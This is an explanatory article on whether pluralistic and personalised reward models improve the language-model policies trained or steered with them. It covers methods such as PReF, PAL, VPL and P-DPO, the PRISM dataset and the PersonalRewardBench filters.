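# Do pluralistic reward models improve the policies trained or steered with them? Benchmarks and evidence

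## What it means for a pluralistic reward model to improve a policy

A reward model gives a language model's answer a high score if people would probably like it and a low score if they probably would not. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, and sometimes to steer a finished chatbot while it writes. The usual reward model is pooled, meaning that its builders fit it to everyone's judgements together and ignore who made each one. A pluralistic reward model represents how people differ. It may give an answer a separate score for each user or group, or a distribution of scores across a population.

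The language model that writes the answers is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. The practical question about pluralistic reward models is whether a policy trained or steered with one gives people better answers than they would otherwise get. "Better" can mean several things, and some of them conflict.

### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a record of which answer a given person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method. Developers take an existing language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y, and adjust the weights until these numbers match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

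"Agree" has an exact meaning, which comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. The probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score gap of 0 between two answers means each is equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. In training, each pair contributes a loss of −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is large when the model scores the rejected answer higher.

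The pooled version has one reward function r for the whole population, while a personalised reward model has a separate function r_i for each person i. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write the probability that person i prefers A to B as σ(r_i(x, A) − r_i(x, B)), which differs from the pooled formula only in replacing r with r_i.

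### From scores to text

A score does nothing for anybody until it changes what the policy writes. Four methods for bringing this about recur throughout the research.

Best-of-N is the simplest method. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change. The method can only pick from the answers the policy generated, so if they all share a tone that a user dislikes, even a perfect model of that user won't help. For the related method of fine-tuning the policy on its highest-scoring answers, Lambert recommends a control that picks answers at random. If the reward model's picks do no better than random ones, either the scores or the candidates carry no useful signal. The same control makes sense for best-of-N.

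Reward-guided decoding steps in earlier, while the answer is still being written. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the k most likely next tokens at each step and give each candidate v a combined score:

score(v) = the policy's own score for v + w × r(text so far, with v added)

The simplest variant picks the token with the highest total score. The weight w sets how much the reward counts, and with w = 0 the policy generates text as usual. In the reported tests, the average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, and large weights made the text less coherent. The method also requires the reward model to score fragments, although people judged whole answers.

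PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, changes the policy itself by reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy. A further penalty, of weight β, keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of its earlier self, known as the reference model. This stops it from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of each answer would be

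π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

so every answer starts from its old probability and gains or loses according to its score. A small β means a weak penalty and a strong pull towards high scores.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. The formula above can be rearranged to give the reward that would have produced a given policy from its reference model, which is β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that is the same for all answers to the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. A policy tuned with DPO therefore contains an implicit reward model, which is personalised if the policy also takes the user's identity as an input.

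Compute and speed strongly influence which method researchers choose. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, argue that running reinforcement learning separately for every user is infeasible at scale and that best-of-N is too slow. That leaves reward-guided decoding, which uses one shared policy and adds a user-specific reward score during generation.

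### A 60/40 split

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooled training fails minorities. In the paper's example, 60% of people prefer a direct answer to a prompt, while 40% prefer an answer with careful caveats.

If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a pooled reward model fits best when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, which gives a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. This gap accurately summarises the population's preferences, but a policy that maximises the score always gives A, so 40% of people get the answer they like less. A policy that gives each person their preferred answer satisfies everyone. Answering at random in proportion to opinion, with A 60% of the time and B 40%, satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of people on average, fewer than the 60% satisfied by always answering A.

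| What the policy does | Satisfied among those who prefer A | Satisfied among those who prefer B | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Each person's own favourite | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A or B at random, 60/40 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| A or B at random, 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The harder developers optimise, the closer a real policy comes to "always A". Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often. At β = 1, the formula for the optimum gives A 60% of the time, exactly the split in the population. This rises to 88% at β = 0.2 and 98% at β = 0.1. Best-of-4 gives A 94% of the time, because it returns B only when all four drafts are B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in scores into a large shift in output. They also note that many developers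 replace the individual votes with the majority's verdict before training. The data then look as if everybody preferred A, so even the 0.405 gap in scores is lost.

A policy that always follows the majority fully satisfies fewer people as the number of questions they disagree on grows. If people split 60/40 on each of three questions, and their answers are independent, such a policy matches all three preferences of only about 22% of them.

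With more than two answers, though, a pooled model doesn't always give the largest group's favourite the highest score. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem showing that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the scores rank answers by how often each one beats a randomly drawn rival, a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 40% of people like A best, 35% like B best, 25% like C best, and everyone in the two larger groups puts C second. C beats A with 60% of people and B with 65%, so it gets the top score even though only a quarter of people like it best. Pooling can therefore produce a compromise as well as a majority choice, and a compromise may suit people well enough that personalisation adds little.

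The example assumes two camps with fixed tastes, but the same 60/40 data would also come from a population in which everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A six times out of ten. In that population, always answering A is the best anyone can do, and modelling individuals gains nothing because they have no stable tastes to model. The two cases differ in self-consistency, the rate at which a person's repeated judgements agree, which is 100% with fixed camps and 52% with near-indifference. Real people presumably fall somewhere between.

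One choice per person is not enough to tell these populations apart, as Halpern and colleagues explain for an even split. Under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to recover the types of people in the population. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices alone do not identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. The two results rest on different assumptions, but under either one, a dataset with only one choice per person is a poor basis for a pluralistic reward model.

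### Three different aims

The rows of the table correspond to different ideas of what the policy should do. Serving each individual means giving each person the answer they prefer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines "steerable" pluralism as a model's ability to reflect a given perspective faithfully on request. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as steerable pluralism, with the individual user's values as the perspective. Somebody still has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt. If the categories are broad, such as nationality or age group, the model can stereotype people instead of serving them.

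Protecting groups is a separate aim, and it matters mainly when one policy has to serve everyone. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tests a case where a majority wants positive film reviews and cares little about length, while a minority wants concise reviews and cares little about tone. A policy trained on a single pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness. The paper also proves that there is a minimum gap between the pooled reward and a group's own reward, which grows as the group's tastes become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. It proposes learning one reward model per group, then training the policy to maximise the score of whichever group is worst off. In the 60/40 example, if both camps care equally, that policy answers A half the time. Overall satisfaction falls from 60% to 50%, but someone with this aim would accept the loss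 because the share satisfied in the worse-off camp rises from none to half.

The third aim is to reflect the spread of opinion in a population. Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as the population is. This is the right target for simulating a survey but an odd one for advising a person, who would get an opinion sampled at random from the population. It also requires specifying a population, and the model will often express common opinions even when they are harmful. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) pursues this aim with a set of reward functions, each with its own policy. In the example, about six in ten of the functions would rank A above B. The method is meant to counter what the paper calls preference collapse, in which training with methods such as PPO amplifies majority views and makes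 answers less varied.

These aims can pull against each other. Moving from "always A" to a faithful 60/40 mix is progress by the standard of reflecting opinion, and by the standard of serving individuals it is a step back, from 60% to 52%. A claim that a pluralistic reward model "improves" a policy is incomplete until it names the aim. (Sorensen and colleagues describe one more kind of pluralism, which they call Overton: a single answer that sets out every reasonable view.)

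### Four links in a claim of improvement

Suppose the aim is to serve individuals. The route from a new reward model to a better-served person has four links, and a study may test any number of them:

1. The reward model predicts people's choices better.
2. The policy's output changes as a result.
3. A judge prefers the changed output.
4. The people concerned prefer it.

Prediction is the easiest to test. The usual measure is held-out accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs kept out of training in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. People don't always repeat their own choices when shown the same pair again, which limits how high accuracy can go. Accuracy also depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much. A model that scores the preferred answer 0.01 higher and a model that scores it 3 higher are counted as equally correct on that pair, yet they would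 produce very different policies under PPO.

A reward model that predicts preferences more accurately may still barely change the text a policy produces. Best-of-N sampling needs candidates that differ in the respect a user cares about. Reward-guided decoding needs sensible scores for unfinished sentences, and Rezk and colleagues point out that accuracy on complete answers cannot show whether a reward model provides those scores.

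When the output does change, whether it counts as an improvement depends on who judges it. The weakest judge is the reward model that did the steering. Khanov and colleagues report that their method raised the average reward by 19.56% over ordinary decoding, but they measured this with the same reward model that guided the decoding, so the gain shows that the steering worked, not that the answers improved. They therefore also asked GPT-4 to compare answers, and it rated theirs as better or equal in 64.33% of cases. This is a more independent test of general quality, but it is little evidence of whether a particular person got what they wanted, because GPT-4 wasn't judging on behalf of anyone in particular. Other studies have a language model imitate a specific user and choose between answers, which tests this more directly if the imitation is good.

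Testing the last link requires the people whose preferences went into the reward model to come back and compare answers without knowing which system wrote which. Few studies do this, because it is slow and expensive. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did it with 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier for PRISM, a public preference dataset.

### Better than what?

Even a clear judgment from the right people means little without the right comparison. PRISM-X is a useful template because each participant talked to a personalised policy and three alternatives, and comparing it with each alternative rules out a different explanation for a win by the personalised policy.

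Comparing a policy with an untuned model shows whether the whole process improved it. "Untuned" here means only that the model was not trained on the participants' data; the base model in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had already been through its maker's general preference training. A win over such a model does not show that modelling differences between people helped, because training on their ratings may only have taught the policy qualities that nearly everyone likes.

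To show that a pluralistic reward model improves a policy, a study must compare that policy with one tuned on the same preferences pooled across users. Kirk and colleagues trained one policy with ordinary DPO and another with a personalised variant, on the same data from the same people, so the main difference between them was a learned representation of each user. The gap between these two policies is the benefit of modelling differences between users. It can understate how well the personalised policy fits individual users, because pooled tuning can also produce some personal fit. People with different tastes tend to ask different questions, and a pooled policy can learn which style suits which kind of question.

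Another way to personalise a policy is to describe the user in its prompt, which takes no training and no reward model. Kirk and colleagues tried short demographic descriptions as well as fuller profiles, which GPT-4o wrote from each participant's survey answers, conversations and past ratings. One of Rezk and colleagues' baselines instead puts examples of the user's earlier choices or writing into the prompt. If a description or a few examples please the user as much as a personalised reward model does, the user gains from personalisation but the reward model has added nothing.

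## How the reward models under test represent different people

The most direct way to represent differences between people would be to train a separate reward model for each person, but hardly anyone supplies enough data. Shenfeld and colleagues say this usually requires thousands of preference pairs, but a typical user might provide ten. Personalised methods therefore use everyone's choices to learn how answers and tastes vary, then learn a small representation of each person, which can be a few weights, a point in a space, a paragraph of text or a vector inside the policy. Other methods model only the spread of opinion, without representing individuals.

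### Weighted sums of shared rewards

Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF, for "personalization via reward factorization". It gives person i the reward

r_i(x, y) = Σ_j λ_ij φ_j(x, y)

Here φ_1 to φ_J are base reward functions that everyone shares, and λ_ij is the weight person i puts on φ_j. A single neural network computes all J base scores from the prompt and the answer. In the experiments, J was six or eight.

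Suppose a reward model has two base functions, which happen to track brevity and warmth. Answer A is brief and cool, with base scores (1, 0), and answer B is long and warm, with (0, 1). Someone with weights (1.5, 0.5) scores A 1 point higher than B and picks it 73% of the time, while someone with weights (0.5, 1.5) picks it 27% of the time. Doubling the first person's weights keeps their ranking of answers the same but raises the 73% to 88%. The ratio of the weights therefore represents a person's taste, and their size represents how consistently that person picks the answer they score higher.

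Nobody tells the network that its functions should mean brevity or warmth. It has to find useful ones from the choices alone, and this is hard, because both the weights and the base scores are unknown and the model multiplies them together. Training from random starting values gave unstable results, so Shenfeld and colleagues proceed in stages:

1. They arrange the choices in a table with a row for each person and a column for each preference pair. An entry is 1 if the person chose the first answer and 0 if they chose the second.
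2. They apply singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of approximating a large table by the product of two thin ones. Keeping the J largest components gives each person J starting weights and each pair J starting scores.
3. They train the network to reproduce those starting scores from the text of each pair.
4. They adjust the network and the weights together until the Bradley-Terry formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

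The penalty is there because the choices alone do not fix the scale of the weights and base scores. Doubling every weight and halving every base score would leave all the predictions the same.

Adding a new user is much easier because the base functions stay fixed. Only the user's J weights are unknown, and finding them is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution. Ten to twenty comparisons are enough, partly because PReF selects each comparison based on the user's earlier choices. After each choice, it calculates which combination of weights is still most uncertain and generates two responses that differ in just that respect. For example, a user who has repeatedly picked brief responses over long ones will next see a pair that differs in something else.

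*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula. Its base rewards are weighted combinations of the 4,096 numbers that an existing, frozen reward model uses to represent an answer. It skips the SVD and fits all the weights to the choices at once, averaging the errors within each person first so that prolific raters don't dominate. A new user again needs only a set of weights on the base rewards.

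The main difference is that LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so each person's reward is a weighted average of the base rewards. This keeps the fitting stable when a person has made only a few choices, but it restricts what the model can express. The model needs a separate base function to represent a dislike of warmth, because the weight on the function that rewards warmth cannot be negative. It also has less room to treat one person as decisive and another as nearly indifferent, because everyone's weights have the same total.

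Weighted sums have a practical advantage for generating answers. Bose and colleagues point out that developers can train one policy per base reward and then use existing methods to combine those policies for any set of weights, so the number of policies depends on the number of base rewards, not the number of users.

### Ideal points

PAL, short for "pluralistic alignment", starts from an idea that the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each person has an ideal point in a space that also contains the answers, and prefers whichever answer lies nearer to it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, learn the space itself with a small network f, which takes a language model's representation of the text as its input. In the variant called PAL-A,

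P(A preferred to B) = h(‖f(x, B) − f(a_i)‖² − ‖f(x, A) − f(a_i)‖²)

where a_i is person i's ideal point and h is any increasing function that turns a gap into a probability, such as σ. In an earlier preprint of the same work, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) note that their "reward" is really a cost, since a smaller distance means a better answer. Anyone using it for best-of-N would have to reverse the sign.

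PAL learns K prototype points that everybody shares and places each person at a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Learning a separate point for every person would take too much data. For a new user, PAL has to learn only the K weights, and it can use the average of the existing users until the new user has made some choices. A person whose taste lies outside the range that the prototypes span gets the closest mixture.

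Ideal points represent preferences for moderation well. Suppose the space has one dimension, length in hundreds of words, and someone's ideal is 2. A 100-word answer is at distance 1 and a 400-word answer is at distance 2, so the squared distances differ by 4 − 1 = 3. With h = σ, this person picks the shorter answer 95% of the time, even though they would have liked it to be longer.

The model is closer to a weighted sum than it looks. Expanding the squared distance gives three terms. One depends only on the answer and is the same for everyone, and another depends only on the person and cancels when two answers are compared. The remaining term is −2 f(x, y) · f(a_i), a weighted sum in which the coordinates of f(a_i) act as the person's weights. In the other variant, PAL-B, the ideal point depends on the prompt, so the model can represent someone who wants brevity in a recipe and detail in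 medical advice. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B is a special case of their own formula. If PReF, LoRe and PAL perform differently, the cause is therefore more likely to be their constraints and training procedures than fundamentally different assumptions about preferences.

### Inferring a person from a handful of choices

With weights or ideal points, adding a user means solving a small fitting problem. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a network to make the inference in one pass instead. Their method, VPL, has two parts. An encoder takes several of a person's past preference pairs and outputs a probability distribution over a vector z, the "latent variable" that stands for whatever is distinctive about that person. The reward model then takes z as an extra input, giving r(x, y,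 z). Training adjusts both parts to maximise

E[ln σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z))] − KL(q(z | D_i) ‖ p(z))

where A is the answer that person i preferred, D_i is a set of that person's choices, q is the encoder's distribution and E is the average over values of z drawn from q. The first term rewards correct predictions. The KL term measures how far q has moved from a default distribution p(z), the same for everyone. It discourages the encoder from giving each training user an isolated spot of their own. A new user is then more likely to land in a region where the reward model's scores make sense.

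To add a user, the system runs a few of their choices through the encoder, without changing any weights. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a short survey in which the user answers two to eight questions from a known set. The width of the resulting distribution indicates how uncertain the model still is, which helps in picking the next question. However, the encoder is fixed after training, so if it learned to work from eight answers, it may make poor use of a twentieth, whereas a regression keeps adjusting as a user's answers accumulate.

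Poddar and colleagues also found that different values of z produced rewards of very different sizes. This makes it hard to train one policy for everybody, because users with larger rewards have more influence on the updates. They therefore replace an answer's score with the average probability that it beats other answers in the data, so that every user's rewards lie between 0 and 1. The same concern applies to reward-guided decoding, where a single weight w would steer much more strongly for users with large scores.

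*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the same two-part design but changes how z enters the reward model. z influences the score more when the evidence about a user is clearer, so a user with ambiguous choices gets a score closer to a general-purpose one.

Group preference optimisation (GPO), which Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without a user vector. A "group" here can be a country, a demographic category or one person. For each group the data consist of points (x_k, y_k), where x_k represents a prompt together with one possible answer and y_k is how much the group likes that answer. (This is a slight change of notation, since x has so far meant the prompt alone.) In each training step, the method picks a group and splits its points at random into m examples and n − m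 targets. A transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, then predicts the targets from the examples, and training maximises

Σ_k ln p(y_k | x_k, (x_1, y_1), …, (x_m, y_m)), summed over the targets k = m + 1 to n

The order of the examples doesn't affect the prediction, and the transformer predicts each target separately. After training on many such splits, it can use examples from a group that wasn't in its training data to predict the rest of that group's preferences without further training. Zhao and colleagues developed it on opinion surveys, where y_k is the share of a group that chose a given option. Best-of-N or PPO can in principle use the predicted scores, but liking a survey option is different from liking a chatbot's answer.

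### Descriptions in words

SynthesizeMe represents a person as text. It is designed for users with about 5 to 15 preference pairs and works in three steps (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*).

A language model receives some of the pairs of answers the user has compared, but not the user's choices. For each pair, it reasons about which answer this person might prefer and why, then makes a prediction. The method discards any reasoning that led to a wrong prediction. It repeats this process ten times on random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some further choices by the same user. The language model then turns these explanations into a short persona. With the persona as context, the method runs another ten rounds of the same procedure to select the most informative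 of the user's past choices as examples.

The persona and the examples then go into the prompt of the scoring model, which can be an ordinary language model acting as a judge or a fine-tuned reward model. Adding a new user takes the same three steps and changes no model weights. A user could read the result and object to it, and it can be reused with another language model.

The checking step is weaker when a user has few choices to hold back. If three are held back, a set of explanations that predicts no better than chance will still get all three right one time in eight. Among ten independent sets like this, there is a 74% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. An explanation can also predict a choice correctly but be wrong about the reason for it. Someone who picked a short answer may have wanted brevity, or may have disagreed with the long one.

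SynthesizeMe's persona could also be put directly in the policy's prompt, so the comparison with plain prompting matters more for SynthesizeMe than for any other family of reward models.

### User embeddings inside the policy

Personalised DPO (P-DPO) has no separate reward model. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give each user an embedding, a set of learned numbers that the system places before the prompt like extra words. Training adjusts the embeddings and the policy together. In one version, a user's embedding is a shared embedding plus a personal offset. In another, it is a weighted combination of K shared components, much like the prototypes in PAL. Kirk and colleagues used the second version for PRISM-X, with each embedding ten tokens long.

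For a preference pair in which user u chose A over B, the loss is

−α ln σ(β ln[π(A | x, u) / π_ref(A | x)] − β ln[π(B | x, u) / π_ref(B | x)])
− (1 − α) ln σ(β ln[π(A | x, u_0) / π_ref(A | x)] − β ln[π(B | x, u_0) / π_ref(B | x)])

The two lines are identical except that the upper one uses the embedding of the person who made the choice and the lower one uses a generic embedding, u_0. The upper line trains the policy on what this user likes. The lower line uses everybody's choices to fit the generic embedding to what people like in general. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two lines. At α = 0 only the generic line remains and the method amounts to ordinary pooled DPO. Li and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their experiments with simulated preferences.

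A user who wasn't in the training data gets the generic embedding, though the policy can also take a text description of the user if they have supplied one. Unlike PReF, LoRe, PAL and VPL, the method as published has no quick way to learn a new user's embedding from a few choices.

P-DPO belongs among pluralistic reward models because, like any policy tuned with DPO, it contains an implicit reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its score in full as

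r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

where Z(x) is the factor that makes the policy's probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive, but it is the same for both answers in a pair and so cancels when the model compares them. What remains depends only on how much more likely each answer has become since training began. Researchers can calculate that from the policy's own probabilities, and so measure the held-out accuracy of a P-DPO policy like that of any other reward model.

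Predicting that a user picks A over B 73% of the time requires a reward gap of 1. With β = 0.1, training has to multiply the policy's odds of writing A instead of B by e^10, or about 22,000, to produce that gap. Spread over a 100-token answer, that is an increase of roughly 10% per token.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any preferences that a separate Bradley-Terry reward model can. Even so, a test of P-DPO is only indirect evidence about separate reward models. A separate reward model has to score drafts the policy has just written, or fragments of them, and errors on unfamiliar text can ruin the result. A P-DPO policy is trained on a fixed set of pairs and then generates text without this scoring step. If people like a P-DPO policy no better than a pooled one, the cause may be the embeddings or the training, and PReF with best-of-N might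 still have done better. If they like it more, that doesn't show that a separate reward model could have steered the policy equally well.

### Models that need no user identity

Distributional preference learning gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. Poddar and colleagues, who use it as a baseline for VPL, describe two versions. One predicts a mean μ and a variance s² for each answer. If the scores follow a normal distribution and are independent across answers, then

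P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version is categorical, which means that it assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels and can therefore have two separate peaks, one for each camp.

Unlike a pooled model, a distributional model can flag divisive answers. Everyone may mildly like one answer, while half the population loves another and half dislikes it. If the two have the same average score, a pooled model would treat them alike. A distributional model gives the divisive answer a larger variance, so a cautious developer could avoid it. But the model can't identify which users are in which half, so it can't tailor answers to individuals. A large variance also doesn't prove that people disagree, since it could come from each person being unsure.

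Pairwise calibration, the criterion behind *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, uses a set of complete reward functions. The set is calibrated if, for every prompt and every pair of answers,

share of reward functions with r(x, A) > r(x, B) = share of people who prefer A to B

The training signal is the share of people on each side, so nobody's identity is necessary and disagreement counts as information instead of noise.

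Calibration constrains one pair at a time, so it does not determine which preferences go together. If two questions each split people 60/40 in favour of A, a calibrated set of ten equally weighted functions could have the same six favour A on both questions, or as few as two. A given reward function therefore need not resemble any actual person, and to serve an individual, a developer would also need a way to match users to functions.

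### Many choices per person, or many people per pair

Some of these models need preference data with many choices from the same person, while others need many people to judge the same pair.

| Model | What it holds about a person | How a new person joins | Several choices per person? | Several people per pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | Weights on base rewards | Fit the weights to 10–20 answers | Yes | Yes |
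| LoRe | Mixture of base rewards | Fit the mixture to a few choices | Yes | No |
| PAL | Mixture of prototypes | Fit the mixture to a few choices | Yes | No |
| VPL | Distribution over z | Run the encoder on a few choices | Yes | No |
| GPO | Examples given as input | Supply examples | Yes, for each group | Only to measure a group's shares |
| SynthesizeMe | Persona and examples | Repeat the three steps | Yes | No |
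| P-DPO | Embedding in the policy | Use the generic embedding | Yes | No |
| Distributional preference learning | Nothing | Nothing to add | No | No |
| Pairwise calibration | Nothing | Nothing to add | No | Yes, to measure the shares directly |

Pairwise calibration can take the shares directly from the data only if many people judge each pair. With five judges and a true split of 60/40, the observed share is typically off by about 22 percentage points. A developer without enough judges has to estimate the shares by pooling similar pairs.

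PReF needs overlap for a different reason. If no two people judge the same pair, each column of its table has a single entry, so the SVD has no agreement or disagreement to detect and each component describes a single user. LoRe, PAL and VPL avoid this problem by comparing texts. If one person picks a brief answer about cooking and another picks a brief answer about tax, their networks can treat the two choices as evidence of the same taste. This works only if the text representation captures the qualities on which people differ. It also makes taste hard to separate from topic, because a person who always picks brief answers about tax may only think that tax questions deserve brief answers.

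PReF needs overlapping judgements, but PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so their judgements don't overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore could not train PReF on the dataset as it stood. Instead, they had GPT-4o imitate the participants and produce 50 simulated judgements for each pair. The base functions PReF learned from this data reflect GPT-4o's simulation of how those people differ, while LoRe could learn from the participants' actual choices.

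## Preference data collected from real people

PRISM is the main public dataset for this research because it links each rating of a chatbot's answer to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) collected it in late 2023 from 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries, using Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Samples of about 300 people each from the UK and the US roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and 33 smaller national studies cover the rest of the world. The participants are still more White, Western and educated than the world's population.

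### How PRISM works

Participants first completed a survey in which they wrote instructions for an ideal AI in their own words, described their values, and rated the importance of various qualities in an AI's answers. Nearly everyone wanted answers to be factual, fluent and helpful, and these qualities received average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. Participants disagreed far more about whether an AI should reflect their own values, which they rated 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

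Each participant held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something connected with their values, and two on something controversial where they live. They wrote an opening prompt and saw answers from up to four of 21 language models. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model continued the conversation, giving two answers per turn, which the participant rated in the same way. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length would not drive the ratings. The study collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings.

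Reward models usually need preference pairs, so researchers have to convert these ratings. Four rated answers give six pairs and two give one, for a maximum of about 67,000 pairs, or 48 per person. The pairs are not independent, so one careless rating among four affects three of the six pairs. Pairs from later turns compare two answers by the same model, which tend to be more alike and receive closer ratings.

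Researchers also keep different pairs from PRISM, so two results reported on it may come from quite different data. Ryan and colleagues drop pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10 points. Rezk and colleagues use a version that averages 22.1 pairs for each person in training and 14.5 for each new person.

The 50-word limit also makes it hard to detect a preference for depth or careful structure. The answers came from models available in 2023, so a reward model trained on them has to score much longer text from much newer policies.

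### Taste or topic

PRISM is limited as a test of pluralistic reward models mainly because participants wrote their own prompts, so few people judged the same answers. Two people who typed the same question would still each see answers from only four of the 21 models. If those models were picked at random, the two people would have fewer than one in common on average, and a shared model might word its answer differently each time.

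This makes it hard to tell a difference in taste from a difference in topic. Kirk and colleagues give the example that if men asked about aliens more often, and GPT-4 happened to be weak on that subject, men would appear to dislike GPT-4. A personalised reward model could make the same mistake about one man and still predict his held-out choices well while he kept asking about aliens, but it would go wrong when he asked for a recipe. High accuracy on similar questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned someone's taste.

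Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted the topic. About 11% of the associations were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel. But 84% of the clusters of closely similar prompts came from groups at least as diverse as a random sample. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked "Does God exist?", and their preferences differed even though the question was the same.

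Topic therefore doesn't explain all the disagreement in PRISM. It may still explain much of what a personalised reward model learns about an individual, because people's tastes can be tied more closely to their interests than to their age or religion.

### PersonalRewardBench and its three filters

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench to test personalised reward models on pairs of answers where personal taste could plausibly matter. They started with PRISM and 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. They then used three filters to remove most of the data.

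| Data remaining | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Prompts judged personalisable | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs on which automated judges disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (723) |

(The starting figure for PRISM matches its number of rated answers, not pairs. Ryan and colleagues give the final number of PRISM users as 720 in one place and 723 in another.)

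The minimum of five pairs is unavoidable, since a method needs some of a user's choices to learn from and others to predict. It removes more than nine in ten Chatbot Arena users, so a score on that half of the benchmark measures how well a method predicts the choices of people who came back repeatedly to compare chatbots. Many visitors come to test the models, and their tastes may not be typical.

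For the next filter, GPT-4o-mini judged whether reasonable people could disagree about how to answer each prompt. A request to sort seven numbers fails this test, while a request to explain gravity to a five-year-old passes. After some tuning, the filter agreed with the researchers' labels 83% of the time. It is fair to test reward models on the remaining prompts, where personalisation might help, but the scores don't measure accuracy across everything people ask.

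The last filter most affects what a score means. Five language models judged each pair, with the answers in both orders, and Ryan and colleagues removed the pairs on which all five agreed. This removes pairs where one answer is nonsense or the user probably clicked the wrong button. It also removes many pairs where a good general sense of quality would predict the user's choice, which pushes the scores of non-personalised models towards 50%. So 60% accuracy on this benchmark may be harder to reach than 70% on unfiltered data.

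Some of the pairs left after filtering divide people because their tastes differ, while others contain answers so evenly matched that anyone's choice is close to random. Personalisation can help only with the first kind. The filter may also bias comparisons between methods. Ryan and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as one of the five filtering models and also tested it as a judge, after removing many pairs that it had probably got right. Fine-tuned reward models had no part in the filtering, so it probably removed fewer of the pairs they would have got right.

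The filters also make gains look larger than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose a personalised reward model gains five points of accuracy on the final Chatbot Arena pairs and none on the pairs removed by the last two filters. Its gain across all the pairs from these frequent users would be about 0.7 points. For PRISM, where the filters keep more of the data, it would be about 1.6 points.

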